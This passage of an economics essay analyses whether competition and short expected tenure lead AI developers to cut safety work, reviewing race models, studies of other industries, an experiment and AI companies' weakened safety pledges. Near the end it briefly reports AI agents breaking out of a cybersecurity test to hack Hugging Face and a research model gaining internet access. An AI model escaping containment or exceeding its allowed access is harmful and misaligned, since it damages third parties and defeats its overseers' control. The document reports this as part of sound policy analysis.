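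Some evidence suggests that competition improves conduct more broadly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* summarises a study in which firms under competitive pressure committed less misconduct, spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their product markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only for those facing competition. We would expect this if customers punish misconduct by switching to a rival. The effect may not hold for misconduct that customers like.

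Business customers who complain about an AI model's refusals are somewhat like drivers at an emissions test. But the same customers want a model that doesn't invent facts, and in that respect an AI developer is more like a supermarket.

Outside inspection of AI developers could have the same problem that Becker and Milbourn found. If developers choose and pay their own certifiers, they may compete for business by being lenient. A regulator could instead assign certifiers to developers, or a buyer or insurer could pay for the certification.

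None of these studies measures turnover. Even Bennett and colleagues' result depends on stations losing individual customers, not on stations closing. The studies can therefore show whether competition raises or lowers quality, but not whether that effect is stronger when firms expect to close soon.

### What an accident costs the seller

Customers can make an accident expensive for the firm responsible by leaving it. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) found that when an American airline had a fatal crash, its shareholders lost money, but much less than the total harm from the crash. They found little sign that passengers avoided the airline before deregulation, and only weak evidence that they did after deregulation. Passengers may have seen a crash as bad luck rather than as evidence that the airline was unsafe, in which case staying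 with it was reasonable.

The economist Savage notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, though it is arguably the most important quality they offer. In theory some airlines should sell extra safety at a higher price, but market failures give mainstream airlines little reason to differ on safety. If passengers, who are on board when a plane crashes, give an airline only a modest incentive to be safe, people who aren't customers of an AI developer are likely to give it less.

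Parents seem to react more strongly to dangerous toys. In *Reputation of Quality in International Trade*, Zhong (2018) matched American product recalls with imports from 1990 to 2009 and estimated each exporting country's reputation, meaning the share of its products that consumers expect to be safe. On average, a 10 percent better reputation raised a country's market share by 14.9 percent. The effect was especially strong for toys and children's clothes, but consumers seemed to ignore reputation for some products, such as lamps.

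Reputations improved so slowly that even an average large exporter would need almost 36 years without a recall to raise its reputation by 10 percent. In Zhong's model, consumers weigh each new year's record against everything they have already bought. If consumers started with weak opinions and a seller sells the same amount every year, its next year makes up about 1/21 of their opinion after 20 years of sales, compared with half after one year.

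An established seller therefore gains little from one more good year, while a newcomer can change its reputation quickly. Leading AI developers have short records, so each year of good or bad conduct should matter more to them. But Zhong studied countries, and a toy factory shares its country's reputation with every other factory there, so a company with its own brand has more to gain from being careful.

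Restaurants offer better evidence on repeat business. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), Jin and Leslie found that chain restaurants had a stronger reason to keep clean because customers judge the whole chain by each branch. Franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's good name while doing less to maintain it. Hygiene also depended on how many customers were likely to return. A restaurant that serves mostly passing tourists is like a firm with a short future, because it won't be selling to the same people next year.

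Even so, posting information improved hygiene further. Inspection scores rose when Los Angeles County gave restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie's 2003 article, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, also reported fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) showed that the hospital result didn't hold up, because a large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades began. Scores are easier to improve than health, so grading AI developers on tests might raise their scores without making their systems safer.

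### What happened after airline deregulation

In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes but kept its safety rules. New airlines entered the market. Among the older ones, Braniff stopped flying in 1982 and Continental went bankrupt in 1983. If turnover by itself made firms careless, airline safety should have suffered.

Many people expected price competition to make airlines less safe. In a later review, Rose describes the worry that earlier limits on price competition had encouraged airlines to compete on service, including safety, and that airlines would now cut whatever passengers couldn't see. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie quotes the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who wrote in 1990 that intense price competition had damaged airline safety.

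In the 1990 study, Rose found no increase in airline accident risk after deregulation, once she accounted for differences such as flight length. In a simple trend fitted to the same data, accident risk falls by about 7 percent a year, or nearly 90 percent between 1957 and 1986.

Regulation probably explains some of the fall in accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to set safety standards and inspect airlines, so even a carrier that expected to fail had to meet those standards. Rose points out that market incentives alone determine an airline's safety only if it would choose to be safer than the FAA requires. Aircraft and air traffic control were also improving. All these factors affected the whole industry at once, so Rose's data can't separate their effects. Accidents might also have fallen faster without deregulation, but there is no comparison group to test this.

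Airlines also have unusually good private monitors. Pilots and cabin crew share the danger with passengers and can see many shortcuts, and insurers can use a long record of accidents to help set premiums.

Turnover among the large airlines was slow. Eleven of Rose's 35 airlines left the industry before 1986, mostly through mergers. Over the sample's 726 airline-years, that is an average displacement hazard of about 0.015 a year. The incident data cover about 23 airlines a year in the 1980s, so even if all 11 had left in the eight years after deregulation, the hazard would have been roughly 0.06 a year, and an airline could still expect to last more than 15 years. The sample excludes commuter airlines and some other small carriers, which may have failed more often.

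Airline deregulation shows that an industry can become more open to entry and failure without becoming more dangerous, at least when it has strong safety rules and its large firms still last a long time. It is weak evidence about an industry that has no such rules and whose firms expect to last two years.

### What carries over to AI developers

The best evidence in this group is about firms that are short of money, and it applies most directly to AI start-ups that depend on their next funding round. If these start-ups behave like Rose's small airlines or Cohn and Wardlaw's indebted firms, they will cut safety work when money runs short, starting with work whose benefits are slow to appear and hard to measure. Investors or regulators worried about this could check a start-up's finances as well as its safety policies.

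A leading developer that can easily raise money has more in common with a mine during a boom. It can afford safety research, but using staff and chips for that research delays products that customers are eager to buy. Charles and colleagues' results suggest that giving such a company more money won't make it more careful if the same boom also makes delay more expensive. Money set aside for safety in advance, which managers couldn't move to other projects, might work better.

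The evidence on exit is suggestive but weaker, because bad ratings may cause eBay sellers to leave. The evidence on turnover itself is weaker still. The more recent research better isolates the effects of cash, lenders and demand, but it doesn't measure how long managers expected their firms to survive. Researchers might be able to test the effect directly by studying contracts with fixed end dates. For example, they could check whether franchise holders neglect safety as their contracts run out, and whether they do so less when they expect a renewal.

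The measured effects are also fairly small. A typical difference in debt, profit or cash flow changed injuries or accidents by 5 to 12 percent. Faster turnover cut the value of the hypothetical safety programme by far more, 85 percent, but the figures aren't directly comparable because accidents needn't rise in proportion to a fall in the value of preventing them. The firms in these studies also had to obey safety rules and pay for many of their accidents, which probably limited how far they could cut safety.

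Most of the harm in these studies appeared soon after the neglect that caused it. Rose linked accidents to profits one year earlier, and Cohn and Wardlaw found clear effects of debt on injuries over the following two years. An airline or factory that cuts maintenance will usually still be operating when something breaks, but a developer that neglects research on future AI systems may be gone before the harm appears. The effect of a short expected tenure on that research could therefore be much larger than any effect found in these industries.

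## Models of AI developers who race under a shared risk

The first developer to build a far more capable AI system might dominate the market for a long time. No factory can expect to capture its whole industry by skipping a year's maintenance. An accident with such an AI system could also be a catastrophe that ruins every developer, no matter who caused it, while an airline that loses a plane doesn't put its rivals out of business.

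Economists have begun to model AI firms that race under a shared risk. Their work follows *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how the value of finishing first can lead AI developers to sacrifice safety. This race effect is easy to confuse with the effect of a short expected tenure, because both make firms less careful.

### A prize that lasts

A developer races because it expects the winner to stay ahead, whereas the short-horizon argument assumes that no firm stays ahead for long. Faster turnover after the race would reduce the value of both winning and a safety programme. Firms would therefore be less willing to neglect safety in order to win, but they would also have less reason to fund slow safety research.

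Both the short-horizon argument and the race effect imply that a leader far ahead of its rivals should invest in safety, because it expects to be in business when the research pays off and can accept a few months' delay without losing the race. If the leader has a secure business but a rival close behind, the short-horizon argument implies that it will invest in safety because it has decades ahead of it, while the race effect implies that it will cut safety to stay in front. Google is in this position whenever it holds a narrow lead, since its advertising income could support it for years.

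The race effect and the effect of short time horizons also differ for laggards. A developer that is running out of money and can't catch up has no reason to rush, but it has a strong reason to neglect research that pays off in five years. A laggard that could still win has a reason to cut safety even if its business is secure. If rich, diversified companies cut safety whenever a rival gets close, that is evidence for the race effect, and slowing turnover wouldn't solve the problem.

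### Racing towards a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm splits scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. If more firms divide the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its own into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

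In the model, a firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms expect to lose on average but race anyway.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. The winner earns $300 billion if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe has a 40 percent chance and costs the owners of every firm $200 billion, whether or not their firm raced. With two equal firms, each expects to earn $90 billion from the prize and lose $80 billion from catastrophe, for a net gain of $10 billion. With four equal firms, each expects only $45 billion from the prize, for a net loss of $35 billion. But if one of the four dropped out and the others carried on, it would still expect to lose the $80 billion, so it does better by staying in.

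The example holds the risk at 40 percent, but in the model the risk also rises as more firms enter. UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda explaining that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra chips and staff can make AGI safer because each firm can work on both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with few firms.

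Adding rivals may not always increase the danger. In a different model, Polborn (2025) found that danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and that further competitors make everyone less reckless. All players in that model choose the same level of risky activity, even if some value the prize less than others, and the most reckless player determines which levels can last. The effect of more firms depends on how a model treats their resources and risks, so neither model's result alone is a safe basis for competition policy.

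*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't deter firms from racing, and widens the range of conditions in which they release a technology that does society more harm than good. Each firm expects to suffer the shared loss whether it moves first or second, so the loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. This reasoning fails if one firm's restraint makes the catastrophe less likely, and the models differ mainly on whether it does.

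### Releasing early or waiting for a rival

A firm can also race by releasing a product before finishing its tests. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately first and release it later. In the model, an unsafe system causes an accident as soon as it is released, and the firm then pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

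Suppose a market is worth $100 million a year in profit. Each firm's system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and an accident across the whole market would cost the system's maker $450 million. Releasing without a test therefore loses $10 million on average in the first year (an expected profit of $80 million minus an expected liability of $90 million). If tests are perfect, the two firms together do best by waiting.

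But suppose a firm that moves first keeps 70 percent of the market instead of half. The extra 20 percent is worth $20 million next year, but the firm gets it only if both systems turn out to be safe. If the correlation between the two systems' safety is 0.5, that happens 72 percent of the time, so the head start is worth $14.4 million before discounting. This exceeds the $10 million loss, so each firm releases early. Because both do, neither gets a head start, and each loses $5 million.

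In this model, faster turnover can reduce the incentive to release early. Suppose a newcomer might displace both firms before the second year, a possibility that Choi and colleagues don't consider. At a 10 percent discount rate and a displacement hazard of 0.1, the head start is worth $11.8 million, and both firms still release early. At a hazard of 0.5, it is worth $7.9 million, and each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait. If it expected the other to release early, it would do the same, because the two would then share the first-year loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Above a hazard of about 0.96 a year, both firms wait regardless of what they expect each other to do.

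Turnover makes these firms more careful because the accident comes before the prize. If the harm came a year after release and a displaced firm paid nothing, turnover would make them less careful. The present value of the expected liability would fall from $74 million at a displacement hazard of 0.1 to $49 million at 0.5, against a first-year profit of $80 million, so releasing without a test would become more profitable as turnover rose. Early chatbot errors fit the case of early harm, and neglected research on future systems fits the case of delayed harm.

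Competition can also make firms too slow. If the two systems are so similar that one firm's experience reveals whether the other's system is safe, each firm may wait for its rival to take the risk. This matters when private tests are poor, because both firms then learn something from a release that they can't learn in a laboratory. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, firms in the model go from rushing, to waiting too long for each other, to rightly staying out of the market at first.

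Choi and colleagues find that a firm shouldn't always pay for all the damage it causes, because it doesn't collect all the benefits. If consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the damage. Even with the right liability, firms may race each other. The remaining remedies are to reduce the first mover's advantage, make the firms' technologies less alike, or regulate releases directly.

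### When two firms hold back

In Choi and colleagues' model, one firm's accident can help its rival, which has the market to itself if its own system is safe. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead study a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Their model comes closest to testing the short-horizon argument in a race because it shows what happens when firms care less about the future.

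Two firms each choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change that speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls and that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and may become more likely as the gap widens. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

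Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither firm would gain by changing its own strategy alone. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, tied firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader can pause to let it.

Let g be the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of full speed. Racing raises a firm's profit at rate α, and a rival's racing lowers it at rate β. If both firms slow down to the speed of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. The outcome depends on how these losses compare with the effective hazard, which is the constant danger that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing danger does. The table uses one of the paper's examples, with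 g = ½, α = 2 and β = 1.

| Effective hazard of racing | What the firms can do in equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race | Slowing down costs more than the danger, even if both do it |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace | Slowing down together pays, but slowing down alone doesn't |
| Above 1 | Pace | The danger is large enough for a firm to slow down even against a rival that races |

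In the middle row, the firms can be stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5 percent less than if it raced throughout. In the bottom row, this model differs from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Here the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that pauses makes itself safer.

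Under the model's pacing strategy, the follower always races, because catching up adds no danger while the other firm is ahead. Only the leader has a reason to hold back, and it may extend its lead for a while before doing so. If safety knowledge is too far behind, even the leader races forever, because waiting for that knowledge would take too long.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that a lower discount rate favours pacing when the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, because the worst danger comes late in a race and patient firms give it more weight. If the danger instead jumps to a fixed level once capability passes the safe point and remains at that level, the discount rate does not affect which strategies are equilibria.

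The paper doesn't include displacement by outsiders, but we can infer its effect. If each firm may lose its place for reasons unrelated to safety, and an equally capable newcomer immediately replaces it, the displacement hazard adds to the discount rate, as it did for the safety programme. Faster turnover would then favour racing where the danger grows over time, as the short-horizon argument predicts, but have no effect where the danger is constant.

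The effect may be gradual. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, where danger grows in proportion to the gap, raising the sum of the discount rate and the displacement hazard from 3 to 3.5 lowers the effective hazard to 0.81. Pacing remains possible until the sum reaches about 6.5. The model's unit of time isn't a year, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how much displacement real firms could face before restraint failed.

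Turnover matters more when firms can hide their progress. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With a constant danger of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a longest workable lag of 0.61 units of time when the combined rate is 3, and 0.44 when it is 4. Firms that expect to be gone soon care less about the rival's eventual response. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could help by revealing progress sooner.

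Another assumption in these models is that a disaster costs a firm only its profits. In a real catastrophe, the people who run AI companies would lose much more, even if their company had already been displaced, so turnover can't weaken this part of their motive for restraint.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan quantifies the pressures in a race between three AI labs. The race covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the final payoff for all three.

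When the labs in the model race, they get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. The extra time lets safety research build up before the most dangerous systems arrive.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much another month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. The answer in the model is

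required reduction = N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The prize for winning makes up a share π of everything at stake, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, π of one half and κ of 0.075, the requirement is 8.3 percent a month. A common rule requires only 0.25 percent.

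Discounting accounts for 0.25 of the 8.3 points. Another 0.50 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so a month's delay must reduce the hazard three times as much before the lab thinks it worthwhile. The remaining 7.5 comes from competition for the prize, since each month of delay lowers the lab's chance of winning and raises its rivals' chances, without changing the size of the prize.

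Much of this split follows from what Gan assumed. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and chose κ to produce that result, so any speed the other two pressures couldn't explain had to come from the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the labs need a reduction of only 1.7 percent a month, and the contest matters less.

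The contest's share of the danger also depends on which pressure is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab must first count all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the gap. The two pressures reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger it creates will take larger risks for any prize.

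More labs usually make this race more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 81 percent with four. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger. If each lab instead brings its own fixed danger, each may slow down as the number of labs grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs.

### Adding displacement to the race

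Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year, leaves out any risk that a lab will lose its business before the takeoff period ends. A constant risk of displacement before arrival would enter the payoff formula in the same place as the discount rate. A displacement hazard of 0.5 a year is about 4.2 percent a month, some 17 times Gan's discount rate. The table shows this extension, which isn't in Gan's paper.

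| Displacement hazard before arrival (per year) | Discounting, displacement and uncounted hazard (% a month) | Contest (% a month) | Total required reduction (% a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 0.29 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 13.25 | 7.5 | 20.8 |

At a displacement hazard of 0.5, fear of displacement would speed labs up more than the contest does. Even at 0.1, the formula gives the highest research share the model allows, and the takeoff period ends in less than 15 months. A lab that expects to be displaced in two years wants to reach the payoff before then, so turnover before the finish speeds up the race.

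An exit hazard of about 0.3 a year would explain all of the speed that Gan assumed, with no contribution from the contest. That is close to 0.29, roughly the highest hazard that fits the leading developers' short record, though a hazard near zero fits it just as well. Gan's finding that most of the speed comes from the contest therefore depends on labs being nearly certain to survive until the end. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a hazard of only about 0.04 a year, or an expected tenure of about 26 years, would be enough to explain the assumed speed.

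Turnover after the race ends has the opposite effect, because the prize is a smaller part of what is at stake if the winner's dominance won't last. Gan reports that cutting the prize's share of the stakes from one half to one quarter, with the contest otherwise unchanged, lowers the share of computing power spent on research from 50 to 8 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. A policy that made it easy for customers to leave the winner could slow the race, while one that made today's developers more likely to fail before the race ends could speed it up.

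The model can't show whether turnover would reduce safety research, because every lab spends a fixed 5 percent of its computing power on safety and can change only how fast it develops. Gan fixed this share because serving customers earns nothing in the model, so a lab free to choose would move the computing power it uses to serve customers into safety. Real developers depend on revenue from customers.

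### Rules that bind every developer

The models differ on how much one careful firm can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's calculations, competitors slow down only a little. If one of the three labs adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three labs.

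A voluntary promise by all three labs wouldn't last in Gan's model either, since each would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because the firms in their model watch each other and can respond. A firm that speeds up risks setting off a race, and if racing is dangerous enough, that threat deters both firms without government intervention. Gan's labs can't punish a lab that breaks its promise because each chooses a single research share for the whole period. Voluntary restraint therefore depends largely on whether real developers can see one another's progress in time to react.

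Gan finds that labs would also slow to the common pace if they all published every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would move all of them towards the same danger. Actual publication falls short of this because labs withhold some results and release others late. A less demanding common rule, able to delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, would help less, lowering the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 47 percent.

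Turnover would also affect which common rule best served the labs' joint interest, because labs that expect to be displaced care less about a distant payoff. If today's three labs chose a rule while facing a displacement hazard of 0.5 a year, and gave no weight to their successors, the same extension of Gan's formula suggests that they would settle on a takeoff period of about 30 months. The chance of catastrophe would then be about 48 percent instead of 6 percent. An industry with rapid turnover may therefore agree on limits that are far too loose, which is a reason for a government to set them.

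A rule must also cover newcomers, or the firms that obey it may lose their place to a newcomer that doesn't. Foreign developers pose the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries aren't doing the same.

### An experiment with 338 players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 participants online and paired them as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at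 the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices carried a risk of losing everything, but only for players who won or tied. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which a player chose unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

At the highest risk, the game's payoffs can trap both players in unsafe development. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose safety would get about 59 units each, while two who never did would expect about 7 each. A player who always chose safety against a rival who never did would get only about 5. Choosing safety is far better if the other player is also safe, but slightly worse if not.

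The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent chose unsafe development about as often as those who faced 60 percent. Players' willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

In a further search for patterns in the data, the clearest was that players copied their rivals. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen safety, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. When both players had just chosen safety, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left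 out players' first moves.

These findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because the researchers looked for them only after their predictions failed. A player's earlier choices also affect the race position that is supposed to explain later ones. Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind. A simpler explanation is that players who are behind have less to lose from unsafe choices than leaders do, because the rules don't penalize those choices if the player loses the race.

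The experiment also differs from the models because one player's unsafe choices never harmed the other, so it provides little evidence about shared catastrophe. And because every pair competed under the same rules, it can't show how people would behave without a rival or with a shorter expected stay in the game. A new version could give some players a random chance of being replaced by an outsider, whatever they chose, and delay part of the penalty for unsafe choices by several rounds. If those players chose safety less often than others racing for the same prize, the difference would measure the effect of short tenure separately from the effect of the race.

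## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

To show that AI developers become less careful when they expect to lose their position sooner, we would need to see a developer's safety effort fall as that expectation grew, while its rivals moved no faster than before. Hardly any data on AI companies allow that comparison, because a developer usually starts to fear for its position when a rival releases something better, which also increases the pressure to race.

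Particular cases can still support one explanation over the other. If a company with a secure business cuts safety when a rival gets close, a short expected tenure can't be the reason. If a company runs short of money and drops its slow research but keeps fixing visible faults, a short expected tenure is a much better explanation.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since 2023 the largest developers have published frameworks that describe what they will do if their models become dangerous. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a 2026 letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders pressed three of them to keep their commitments. In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. In 2025 Meta promised to stop developing any model whose critical risks it couldn't reduce. OpenAI promised the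 same year to "halt further development" of models with critical capabilities until it had strong safeguards.

When OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

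Anthropic had added a similar clause to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. Under the clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

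Anthropic went further in February 2026. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches commentary, reports that version 3.0 of the company's policy dropped the 2023 commitment to pause and added safety roadmaps, which are goals the company grades itself on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The commentary also reports that Anthropic published a report in June saying it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

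Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026) quotes the new policy as promising to delay dangerous models "unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic's caution therefore depends on its technical lead, and companies lose technical leads far more often than they lose their business. When Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, it was one point ahead. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, one point is less than a month's progress, so Anthropic could have argued that its lead wasn't significant even while it was in first place.

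A developer's promise that lapses when any rival releases a dangerous system without safeguards may not last long. If the developer has five rivals and each has a 10 percent chance a year of doing this, the combined hazard is about 0.5 a year, and the promise has only a 22 percent chance of still being binding after three years. With ten such rivals, the chance falls to 5 percent. New entrants therefore shorten the promise's expected life even if they never take a customer from the developer.

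None of these clauses mentions how long the company expects to stay in business. Anthropic's 2024 reasoning resembles the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which a firm expects to suffer the shared loss whether or not it holds back. Kaplan's remark is closer to describing the race effect.

Companies with very different prospects have also retreated from safety commitments in similar ways. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cite competitors' conduct. Google and Meta could survive for decades on advertising, so fear of an early exit from the market can't explain their retreat.

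Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI treated its GPT-6 Astra model as having reached the critical threshold, locked it down and took extra precautions, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, still intended to release it soon. OpenAI released it not long afterwards. If the safeguards were not strong enough by then, the release broke OpenAI's promise to halt. Under the framework, OpenAI itself judges whether they were strong enough.

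### Testing time, staff and computing power

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, after previously giving them months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

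The timing suggests a race with Google. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index from OpenAI on 31 March, and OpenAI took it back on 16 April with o3, one of the models whose testing the Financial Times described. OpenAI's survival was, if anything, more secure than before, because it had announced a $40 billion funding round at the end of March. But OpenAI must have planned o3's release before Gemini came out, so losing the lead can explain at most the final rush.

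Google also hurried to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, making it available in late March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a document describing its safety tests. By the time the document came out, o3 was taking the lead. Google called the early version experimental. The delay left outsiders unable to check the tests while people were already using the model, though it doesn't prove that the testing was poor.

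Figures for how much computing power AI companies devote to safety are rare. The best known comes from 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to aligning superintelligent systems. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a year after announcing it. OpenAI had held the technical lead for all but 40 days of that period, so it neglected its best-known programme of long-range safety research while its lead was about as secure as any developer's has been. It also had a hugely popular product to run on the same chips, which makes the case resemble that of the metal mines that became less safe when prices rose.

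Staff figures are also of limited use. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety work. That is a large team for the field, but we can't tell what share of Anthropic's effort goes to safety without knowing how many people were already doing such work. Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 only that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, dealing with them and informing the public. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a meaningful safety team.

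Many of the widely circulated percentages for the industry's safety spending have no traceable source. Even an honestly reported figure would depend on whether the company counted work that improves both safety and sales, such as training a model on human feedback. One policy option that Mowshowitz takes from the AI Futures Project would require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety and alignment. Deciding what counts as safety work would be difficult under this rule too, but companies would have to produce figures that others could compare.

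### Pauses and delays

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI discovered that a group of its AI agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models altogether from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

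Both pauses followed failures that OpenAI could see and that might lead to lawsuits or regulation. Better containment is also useful as soon as it works. Even a company that expected to last only two years would have had good reason to pause, so the pauses don't show that OpenAI would protect research that takes longer to produce benefits. The September pause set OpenAI back 11 days, or about 0.4 points at the index's recent pace, and the company had a strong new model to sell in the meantime.

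Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns from inside the company months before the hacking started. If so, the company acted only once the harm became visible, even though its own staff had foreseen it.

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain by self-interest. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company had put off pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Amodei said the company might wait longer if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by then, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

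At the index's recent pace, the industry advances about 1.6 points in six weeks, more than the margin by which Anthropic took the lead in June. The financial cost of a six-week delay is easier to bear. Based on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, Anthropic earns about $7.7 billion in six weeks, and most of that would continue because it comes from models already on sale. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, the delay would cost roughly $0.8 billion in sales.

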